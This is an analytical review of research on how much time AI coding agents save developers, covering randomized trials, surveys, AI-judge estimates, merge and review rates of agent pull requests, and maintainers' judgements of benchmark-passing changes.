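| What happened | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI | too low |
| Developers held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand | too low |
| Developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI | probably too low |
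| Developers chose different kinds of task because they had agents | unclear |
| The finished work differed in quality, tests or documentation | unclear |

The developers who declined expected the most from AI, so the trial probably missed some of those whom AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made this worse by giving developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

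Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Omitting even a few such tasks can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way and one that takes two hours with AI but 20 by hand. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving is zero. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%.

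The 47% figure may be misleading for two reasons. The developers held back tasks based on how much time they expected AI to save, and such expectations were wrong on average in the first trial. The developer also might never have done the 20-hour job by hand, in which case the agent frees no time.

Unfinished tasks bias the comparison even when tasks are randomly assigned. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they have to do them without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

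The effect of the changes in task type and quality is harder to predict. If developers with AI write more tests, the extra time produces something that the trial doesn't count. If they submit worse code, part of the time they save becomes extra work for somebody else.

For these reasons, METR regards the estimates as a likely lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. Based on conversations with participants, METR also thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

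### Timing several agents at once

Some developers told METR that they could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This was less of a problem in the first trial because developers mostly worked on one task at a time.

Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes instructing an agent on task A, works on task B for the 40 minutes that the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes reviewing the result. If the developer runs a timer for A the whole time, the recorded times are 55 minutes for A and 40 for B. These add up to 95 minutes, although only 55 passed, so the trial understates the time the agent saved.

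Counting only the 15 minutes of attention that A received leaves out any time that A added to B. B may have taken longer because the developer was thinking about A or stopped to answer the agent's questions. If B is a task done without AI, these interruptions make work without AI look slower, and the trial overstates the time AI saves. A developer running five agents has to divide every hour among five tasks from memory.

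A trial could avoid the problem by assigning whole weeks instead of tasks and comparing everything a developer finished in a week with agents and in a week without them. But the weeks would contain different tasks, so somebody would have to decide how much each one was worth, as in the Copilot trials. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer developers would agree to take part, and the results would be less precise.

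### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can still compare an older model with a newer one. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* argues for this approach. Old records of people working without AI cover tasks that AI can now often do alone, and new records are hard to collect, but many people will agree to use last year's model.

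In November 2026, METR ran a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

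The design removes two of the late-2025 trial's problems. Participants can't hold back tasks because everyone gets the same one, and the limit applies to human hours, so an agent can run while its user does something else without distorting the measurement. The task also has a clear score, the script's running time, which an agent can use to check its own progress, but much ordinary software work has no such score. METR published the pilot as a research note, a format for early results that have had less review than its full reports.

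The 1.8 is a ratio between two models, so it doesn't measure the time saved over working by hand. If an unaided person would need 10 hours to reach the same performance, Fable 5 saves 56% of that time. If an unaided person would need only 6 hours, Fable 5 saves 27%, and Opus 4.6 was slowing people down. The pilot is consistent with either case. It is good evidence that results from one generation of models go out of date quickly, at least on tasks like this one.

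### Handing over more of the task

All of METR's trials let people decide how closely to supervise the AI. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examines autonomy more directly. In April and May 2025, 20 students, all regular users of GitHub Copilot, worked on two programming tasks of the same type. They used Copilot for one, which at the time made suggestions that they had to apply and run themselves, and OpenHands, a coding agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the other. They had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order.

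The tasks included fixing bugs and adding features in large open-source projects. The researchers had picked tasks that existing agents could not solve alone. The students solved 25% of them with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent.

The 12.5 minutes leave out the time the agent spent working. Including it, a task took 27.9 minutes, slightly longer than with Copilot. Whether the agent saved time therefore depends on what people do during the other 15.4 minutes. The agent saves half their time if they can use all of those minutes, but adds about 3 minutes if they sit and watch, as one participant described doing. They come out ahead if they can spend more than about a fifth of the wait on something else. Frequent approval prompts can take up more time than the seconds needed to answer them, because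 a developer who has to stay near the screen can't do much else while the agent works.

Chen and colleagues counted minutes only for correct solutions. With 20 participants, that means about 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with the agent, and the two sets of tasks differ, since nobody solved the data-analysis problems without the agent. The net-hours formula also requires the time people spent on failures. Much of the benefit came from chores such as installing the right version of Python and its packages. One student said this took about 8 minutes with Copilot, while the agent did it by itself. A developer whose computer is already set up for the project would gain less. The students were also new to agents, and more of them said they understood Copilot's output better than said they understood the agent's better.

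In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use Cursor's agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in repositories they had contributed to. Some participants gave the agent a whole issue at once, while others asked for one part at a time and read each result before asking for the next. The participants resolved about half the issues. Those who went step by step were more successful, as were those who refined the agent's output instead of starting again.

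The participants chose their own approach, so the results do not prove that working in steps causes success. A developer who already knows how to fix a bug can easily divide the work into steps, and would probably have succeeded anyway. One who doesn't may paste in the whole bug report instead. Kumar and colleagues did not analyze how long participants took, because they had asked them to think aloud, which slows people down. Even if the steps did raise the success rate, how much time they take is unknown.

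The result also depends on the model. In the formula, working step by step raises the acceptance rate, a, but requires more supervision, W. In the net-hours account's example of a task that takes four hours by hand, raising a from 0.5 to 0.7 would justify up to 48 more minutes of supervision per task. If a newer agent succeeds 90% of the time on a whole issue and 95% in steps, working in steps justifies only 12 more minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too old for its results to show which of these cases applies today.

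### Understanding the code afterwards

A developer who lets an agent write code may save time at first but lose some of it later, when the code needs changing. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that could give only short, generic snippets of code, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, and neither group worked without AI.

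The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own program without being able to look at it, apart from the snippets in the questions:

| Question | Score with agent | Score with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
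| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the question about two snippets, so the agent users barely recognized their own programs. But they were about as good as the others at predicting what a change would do, which may matter more to someone fixing a bug. Balepur and colleagues suggest the prediction questions may have been too easy.

Next, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their programs, such as a reset button, using only the chatbot. They did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from better programs added 18 percentage points to the agent users' scores, while understanding those programs less well subtracted about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the overall result because the trial randomized who got the agent, but not how well each student understood the code.

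If the estimates are right, poor understanding made the extended programs worse, but in this experiment better starting code made up for it. The balance could be different in a larger program, after several months, or when the person making the change didn't instruct the agent. The result could also be better if the agent is available for the later change, as it usually would be. The experiment measured the quality of the extended programs, so it doesn't give F in hours.

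The agent group also provides some evidence about approvals. The interface showed each edit and let students accept it, reject it or carry on with the next prompt, which accepted it automatically. The seven students who at some point approved changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions. The 20 who used "accept all" averaged 66%, and the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Some students appear in more than one group.

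File-by-file approval may have made people read the code, which would add to b, the learning benefit in the break-even rule. But the students who approved file by file also knew more about web programming at the start. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, though they treat it as exploratory because there were so few participants. Even the most careful group understood their code less well than the average student who had written it with the chatbot's help. A checkpoint may therefore recover some, but probably not all, of the understanding that developers lose when they stop writing the code.

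Understanding one's own program is different from learning skills that carry over to other programs. Balepur and colleagues cite a 2026 trial at Anthropic by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, as evidence that AI help can also hold back the learning of new skills. This affects all of a developer's later work, including reviews of what agents write, so it would not show up in the hours recorded for a single task.

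### Randomizing the checkpoint

None of these studies randomly assigned human checkpoints. Chen and colleagues changed the whole tool, while the people observed by Kumar and colleagues and by Balepur and colleagues chose how closely to check the work. To isolate the effect of requiring approval, a trial would give the same agent the same kinds of task and randomly assign some runs to stop for a person. It would count everyone's time, including the reviewers', and follow the code long enough to record repairs.

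Such a trial would have to be large. If, as in the earlier examples, one change in twenty has a serious fault and a reviewer catches 30% of those faults, then 5% of changes go wrong without review and 3.5% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,800 changes in each group, or 5,600 in total, which is seven times as many as METR's late-2025 trial had. Measuring the hours lost to those faults would require even more changes, because a few severe faults can account for most of the hours. At Stripe's rate of 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week, a company could collect 5,600 in little more than a month, but it would then have to wait for the faults to appear.

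## Surveys and estimates of hours saved

Few developers will now agree to work without AI for a trial. It is easier to ask them how much time AI saves, or to have an AI model estimate how long their finished work would have taken without AI. Both methods give a guess at H, the unaided hours, rather than a measurement.

### Asking the people who do the work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on the question's wording, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

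METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked for a fraction of the value, in a question designed so that someone who answered "two months" to the first would answer "one half" to the second. The answers to the two questions did not match well, which suggests that many respondents had no firm figure in mind.

METR gives other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in its first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. METR also examined the seven respondents who put the gain at 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had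 overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others, and two more had given too little information to judge. The seventh seemed to have agents doing a great deal of productive work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value.

The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large productivity gain, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer.

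In other surveys, developers estimate how many hours AI saves them. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* reports on a 2025 survey of 3,500 developers and managers, in which 68% of the developers said AI saved them more than 10 hours a week. A year later the share was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

Assuming a 40-hour week makes these answers comparable with METR's. Someone who saves 10 hours does 50 hours' work in 40, a gain of 1.25 times, while a gain of 2 times means saving 40 hours. The surveys roughly agree about 2025, for which METR's respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times. They disagree about 2026, when METR's median on the same question rose to 2 times and most developers in Atlassian's survey reported savings equivalent to a gain of less than 1.25 times. The samples contain different kinds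 of people, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some developers may also have started comparing their current week with last year's AI-assisted weeks instead of with working by hand.

### Estimates by an AI judge

METR's Amy Deng tried to avoid relying on people's impressions by using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. The result is a ratio:

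time savings factor = estimated hours without AI / hours spent with AI

One model condensed each transcript but kept the code changes. A second model then identified the requests that had succeeded and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results without AI. Failed work, abandoned work and agent setup counted as zero hours.

Deng measured the hours with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person was using several agents. Someone who typed in 12 windows, or two hours, and produced work that the judge estimated at eight hours would have a factor of 4.

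The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, including statistical uncertainty. Deng calls them a soft upper bound on the gain, for several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time.
- The judge usually gave longer times than people did. On 34 sessions with human estimates, it was typically within a factor of two or three.
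- The judge tends to assume that a task succeeded if the user quits without complaining, and it can't see that a later session redid the work.
- Staff are faster at their own specialties than a typical experienced engineer.
- Few people spend all day with an agent. A factor of 4 during four hours of coding, followed by four hours of meetings with no gain, comes to 2.5 for the day.

The bound is soft because AI could also help with work outside Claude Code, which the transcripts do not cover. Several staff estimated their own factors at the end of the day, and all their estimates were below the judge's figure.

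The ten-minute windows also miss much of the time people spend reading. If a developer studies a change for 40 minutes without typing, most of that time goes uncounted. This undercount matters most when an agent works alone for a long time. In the session with the highest factor, 196, a person sent two messages and the agent evaluated 23 software tools, which the judge estimated as 785 minutes of work. The method therefore counted only about four minutes of human time, though reading the evaluation could easily have taken longer.

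Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a similar judge for Devin, an agent Cognition sells. Cognition asked 126 users how long the work in 258 completed sessions would have taken without Devin. A session that produced pull requests counts only if the customer merged at least one. If the user supplied a plan, the judge counts only the work of carrying it out.

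About half of the judge's estimates were within a factor of two of the users' answers. Cognition argues that the errors largely cancel out when it adds up many sessions, but this is true only of random errors, not of a bias the users share. If they overstate the unaided time by 30% on average, a total calibrated to their answers will be about 30% too high, however many sessions it covers. Cognition acknowledges that interviewing some of the users itself may have influenced their answers. Its method also leaves out defects that people find after merging.

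Epoch AI, a research group, used only public records to study 41 core contributors to the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It divided those hours evenly among the days when the contributor made the commits, then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

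| Quarter | Contributor-days | Worth at least 12 unaided hours | Worth at least 24 unaided hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with commits estimated at 24 or more hours of work rose from 2% to 8% in a year. The 2% is only two days out of 101, so the rise from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 is stronger evidence. The level is less certain than the trend because the highest of the three estimates for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. A day can also pass 24 hours without AI help if someone commits most of a week's work at once.

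Epoch AI's prompt tells the judges to leave out time spent waiting for code review. That makes sense for H, which counts hands-on hours, but it means the queue for reviewers could double without changing the result. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract the time contributors spent instructing agents or the time reviewers spent reading. A merged change counts in full even if the team later reverts it. Epoch AI treats its figures as only an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

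### Doing different work once it is cheap

*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) illustrates that last point with an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they still finish four documents a day but complete eight pull requests instead of four.

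| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old day's work | 8 hours by hand, 6 with AI | 33% |
| Value, if it equals √(documents × pull requests) | from 4.0 to 5.7 | 41% |
| Time to reproduce the new day's work | 12 hours by hand, 8 with AI | 50% |

If the engineer chooses tasks well, the gain in value lies between the other two. With AI, the engineer could do a third more of everything, so a different mix makes sense only if it is worth at least as much. Reproducing the new mix without AI would take 12 hours, but the engineer could produce more value in that time by writing six documents and six pull requests. Matching the value of the new mix without AI would therefore take less than 12 hours, about 11.3. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) extends the argument to any number of tasks.

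The measures differ more when AI greatly reduces the time a task takes. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% measured on the old work, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on the new work. An AI judge that looks at finished work estimates the largest of the three.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The same week's work would take 156 hours without AI, which suggests a gain of 3.9 times. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the week is no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

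The argument depends on people knowing how much AI speeds up each task, but the participants in METR's first trial did not know this. If people switch to tasks where AI helps less than they think, the order of the three measures can reverse.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked developers what AI let them do that they could not do before, and many described doing the same work faster rather than switching to new tasks. One finished a 90-page document in two days instead of two weeks. If that developer needed the document anyway, the hours it would take to reproduce it without AI are close to the hours saved.

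Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes a similar adjustment for Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code. The estimate would be around 2 if AI used nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, and lower still if much of the code were barely useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median estimate was a factor of 4.

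### Tokens and hours at JetBrains

Some companies judge engineers by how many tokens they use, the small pieces of text by which AI providers bill usage. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tested this measure at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, by comparing the token use and commits of 404 engineers over five weeks in the summer of 2026. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, commits were only about 10% higher. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers used 39 to 240 times as many tokens in the heavy-use weeks as in the light ones.

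In an anonymous company survey, technical staff who rated a coding agent reported a median saving of 10 hours in the past week, with the middle half of answers between 5 and 20. The median was 3 hours among the few who had used the agent only for coding, and 10 among those who had also used it for at least two other kinds of work, such as research or data analysis. The overall median therefore includes time saved on much more than writing software.

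The reported time saved probably also includes time that nobody would have spent. In 58% of the ratings, respondents said the agent had let them do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. These respondents reported a median of 12 hours saved, compared with 4 for the rest. They also used agents for more kinds of work, and Agarwal and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

Sixty-seven people gave a substantive answer when asked what had slowed them down. Of these, 49% described wrong or poor output, 24% problems with the tools (such as setup and outages), 21% prompting and steering the agent, and 18% checking its work, with some answers mentioning several problems. The percentages count answers rather than hours, so they don't show which problem took the most time. Respondents who complained of poor output still reported saving a median of 9 hours.

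The question about hours covered only time saved or lost through the respondent's own tool. A separate question asked about material from colleagues that respondents suspected was AI-generated. Of the 299 people who answered, 55% had handled such material, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The share was 73% among team leads and 50% among everyone else. InfoQ reports that in Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders also said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

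The 1.6 hours include reading that people would have done even if a colleague had written the material by hand, so AI added only part of that time. Some of the material also wasn't code. But a company that adds up its employees' savings without subtracting the extra reading time will overstate the total, most of all for its team leads.

### Which hours each method counts

The net-hours account starts with the hours saved by accepted work (a·H) and subtracts the hours the team spends instructing the agent (S), watching it (W), reviewing its work (R) and making later repairs (F).

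| Method | a·H | S and W | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | respondent's guess | respondent's guess | respondent's own share, as a guess | mostly missing |
| AI judge with transcripts | judge's guess | windows with a typed message | only while the user is typing to the agent | missing |
| AI judge with merged pull requests | judge's guess | missing | missing | missing |
| Token count | missing | missing | missing | missing |

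Of these methods, only a survey question about value accounts for the change in what people work on. It is also the hardest for respondents, who have to imagine both a month without AI and the work they would have chosen to do in it.

The gaps can inflate the estimated savings even if the judge estimates H perfectly. In the net-hours account's example, a four-hour task takes an average of three hours with the agent, so the true factor is 1.3. A judge given only merged pull requests would credit the agent with 2.8 hours per run and subtract nothing. The transcript method would divide the 2.8 hours by the 0.6 hours of instructing and watching, for a factor of 4.7. Even if the counted windows also included all review time, the factor would still be 1.9, because the transcripts omit later repairs and the hours developers spend redoing failed tasks by hand.

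## How much agent work is accepted

The net-hours formula counts only accepted work, so the acceptance rate, a, matters as much as H, the hours a task would take by hand. The acceptance rate is also easier to observe, because anyone can see whether a public project merged a pull request, closed it or left it open. But a project may merge a change without anyone reading it first.

### Finding the agents' pull requests

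Most research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan built by searching GitHub for the traces that five agents leave (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). Codex, Copilot and Cursor start their branch names with "codex/", "copilot/" and "cursor/". Devin has its own GitHub account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The first release had 456,535 pull requests, 90% of them from Codex. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, which has 932,791 pull requests and runs to August 1, 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like.

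The searches miss agents that work under a developer's name and leave no trace. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains an index of coding agents' public output, puts 13 of the 35 agents it tracks in this group. Teams can also switch off the labels that identify an agent's work.

Agents also differ in how much of their failed work becomes public. Copilot opens a pull request when someone assigns it an issue, so its failed attempts stay on record. A developer who runs Claude Code in a terminal can delete a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Claude Code's merge rate therefore probably overstates *a*, which covers every run, including the deleted ones.

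The agents in the 2025 data are now obsolete. Codex accounts for 65% of the 33,596 pull requests, and it had been available for less than three months when collection stopped. A newer release of AIDev has 2.7 million pull requests and runs to November 2025. A few small samples come from 2026.

### Merge rates by agent and task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) used the same data and split the other 29% into 22% that projects had closed without merging and 7% that were still open. Codex raises the average considerably, since projects merged 83% of its pull requests and 51% of those from the other four agents combined.

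Projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make code run faster. All five agents had a higher merge rate for documentation than for bug fixes (92% against 82% for Codex, 71% against 43% for Devin), so differences in which agents did which tasks don't fully explain the gap. Agents may write better documentation than fixes, but people may also check documentation less strictly because mistakes in it do less harm.

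Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had opened in the same repositories without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others had a single commit, which Watanabe and colleagues take to mean that nobody revised them. By that measure, 46% of all the Claude Code pull requests were merged without revision, against 53% of the others. The single-commit test misses corrections a developer made before opening the pull request, and it doesn't distinguish a person's later commits from the agent's.

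Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python repositories, up to November 2025, for *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* Only 9,428 came from agents, and projects merged 77% of those, compared with about 85% of the human ones. Because some repositories merge nearly everything, the researchers also estimated each agent's chance of a merge in a typical repository. This raises Claude Code from 76% to 84.3% and lowers Codex from 90% to 73.5%, which suggests that much of Codex's work went to lenient projects.

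The estimates for mid-2026 come from Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026).

| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues, to August 2025 | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, to November 2025, adjusted | Amplifying, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59% | 84% | 92% |
| Codex | 83% | 74% | 87% |
| Copilot | 43% | 60% | 81% |
| Cursor | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Devin | 54% | 43% | 61% |

The columns don't form a clean trend because the studies differ in what they count. Ehsani and colleagues count open pull requests as not merged, while Mazloomzadeh and colleagues leave them out. Amplifying includes small repositories where developers merge their own work. Some of Copilot's rise may still be real. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) found that projects had merged 69% of 7,581 closed Copilot pull requests from August to November 2025, all in repositories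 with at least 100 stars. The rate for closed Copilot pull requests was 59% in the earlier data behind *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, though that sample had stricter entry rules.

The acceptance rate may be lower inside companies. The software company Tessl (2026) summarizes an interview with Nick Arcolano of Jellyfish, which has data on 250,000 developers. Tessl reports that 80% of human pull requests are merged, compared with 60% of AI-generated ones. But it also says that the rate for AI-generated work fell from 80% to 60% over time, so it is unclear which comparison the data support.

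### Why projects turn changes down

Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human response before closing | 38% |
| Duplicate of other work | 23% |
| Failed build or tests | 17% |
| Unwanted feature | 4% |
| Incorrect code | 3% |
| Incomplete code | 2% |

The rest had rarer problems, such as the wrong branch or a license dispute, or had disappeared from GitHub. Few rejections happened because someone read the code and found it wrong. Reviewers may not have read the other rejected code, so it could also have been wrong.

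*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* reports a similar result from 353 rejected pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. The agent had clearly failed in 36% of them. Another 31% were rejected because of the project's workflow, for example because a newer change had replaced the agent's, and 33% had no apparent reason. The true share of agent failures could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 69%. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 64% of the rejections had no explanation.

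For net hours, the reason for a rejection makes little difference to a. A duplicate saves no time even if its code is perfect, so it lowers a as much as a broken change does. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy, because a better model would reduce failed builds but wouldn't stop two people from asking for the same fix.

Some duplicate pull requests are deliberate. Sohail and colleagues found developers who assigned the same issue to Copilot several times, which produced a new pull request each time. Suppose a developer makes three attempts at a four-hour task and merges the best, for a merge rate of 33%. If the merged attempt takes 1.8 hours of human time, as in the net-hours account's example, and each discarded one takes half an hour, the developer still saves 1.2 hours. If all three take 1.8 hours, the developer loses 1.4 hours. The merge rate is the same in both cases because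 it doesn't measure the time people spend on discarded attempts.

### Does review help a change get in?

Nachuma and Zibran tested which features of a pull request were associated with it being merged, after controlling for differences between agents and the size of the change. Having at least one review had the strongest association. They also read 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, a reviewer had asked for something specific and the agent had supplied it.

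This is a correlation, and Nachuma and Zibran don't claim that review causes merging. Reviewers may spend their time on changes that already look promising. Where a project requires approval, even a good change can't be merged without review.

Across agents, the pattern is reversed. Codex had the highest merge rate in the 2025 data but almost no visible corrections from reviewers. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 364 merged pull requests, and a reviewer's comments or commits had changed 29 of Copilot's 49 but only one of Codex's 167. Both patterns make sense if Codex's users often merged their own requests while Copilot's requests more often went through a project's normal review. In that case, unreviewed changes would tend to be merged quickly for Codex and left waiting for Copilot.

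Sohail and colleagues found that projects merged 78% of the Copilot pull requests in which a developer sent the agent back to do more work, and 62% of the rest. Developers had added their own commits to 38% of the merged pull requests that had no such request, so about 22% of all 7,581 pull requests were merged without follow-up requests or developer commits. When developers did send Copilot back, they typically did so twice. Its first follow-up run was about 8 minutes shorter than its initial run, but nobody measured how long the developers spent reading and writing comments.

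### Merged with no human reviewer

Few sources directly measure how often agent pull requests are merged without a human reviewer. Amplifying's *Autonomy* covers merged agent pull requests in repositories that belong to an organization or have at least 10 stars. Of the 230 it sampled from May 7 to June 5, 2026, 44% had no human reviewer. Amplifying's next published sample covered 268 pull requests from July 16 to August 14, and 55% had no human reviewer.

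Both samples are small. If they were random, each percentage would have a margin of error of about six points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. But the later sample also includes ZCode, a newly listed agent, and only 13% of its merged pull requests had a human reviewer. Amplifying draws about the same number of pull requests for most agents, however widely used they are, so adding one agent with so few reviews can shift the overall percentage. Among the agents in both samples, the reviewed share fell from 88% to 71% for Cursor and rose from 33% to 44% for Claude Code. Together, the two samples suggest that about half of this work has no recorded reviewer, but they are weak evidence that the unreviewed share has risen.

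A pull request counts as reviewed only if GitHub lists a human reviewer other than its author. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who reads and approves Copilot's work therefore counts as a reviewer, but one who launches Claude Code counts as the author, however carefully they read its work. This may partly explain why 80% of Copilot's pull requests in the later sample were reviewed, compared with 44% of Claude Code's. It can't explain all the differences between agents, because Devin also uses its own account and only 32% of its pull requests were reviewed.

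Amplifying's figures measure how often a second person left a record on GitHub. They miss any reading done in an editor, a meeting or a separate review tool, and they may include reviewers who approved a change without reading it. They also cover only public code, and companies may have stricter rules for the private code they sell.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 18,375 merged pull requests made with an agent's support with 95,759 made by people alone, in 391 Java repositories. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours with an agent and 9.7 hours without, although the agent-supported changes were larger. Thirty-six minutes leaves little time for a colleague to notice and read a change. But half of these repositories had three stars or fewer, and many of them may have only one developer. When Watanabe and colleagues compared changes by the same developers in the same repositories,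 the medians were nearly equal, at 1.2 hours for Claude Code's changes and 1.0 for the others. Much of the gap in the Java data may therefore come from differences in who uses agents and in which repositories.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A team that removes the human reviewer usually relies on automated tests instead. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project, would also check whether a change breaks something the tests don't cover, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to modify later.

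METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept agent-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real issues from open-source projects, and an automatic grader scores each solution by running tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 agent-written changes, most of which had passed. The agents used models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which changes were written by humans and which by agents.

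The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or changing standards. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. After this correction, roughly half of the agent changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

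This gap is probably not a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study is more than a year old. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, so later models may have narrowed the gap further. The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used tasks whose solutions averaged more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

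METR's result shows that passing all tests is a weaker standard than the one these maintainers applied, so a project that merges on tests alone can raise its merge rate without any improvement in its agents. The result doesn't imply a 50% chance of a serious fault, because faults vary in severity. A fix that breaks other code can do damage the same day, while a clumsy function that works may cause no trouble until somebody has to edit it.

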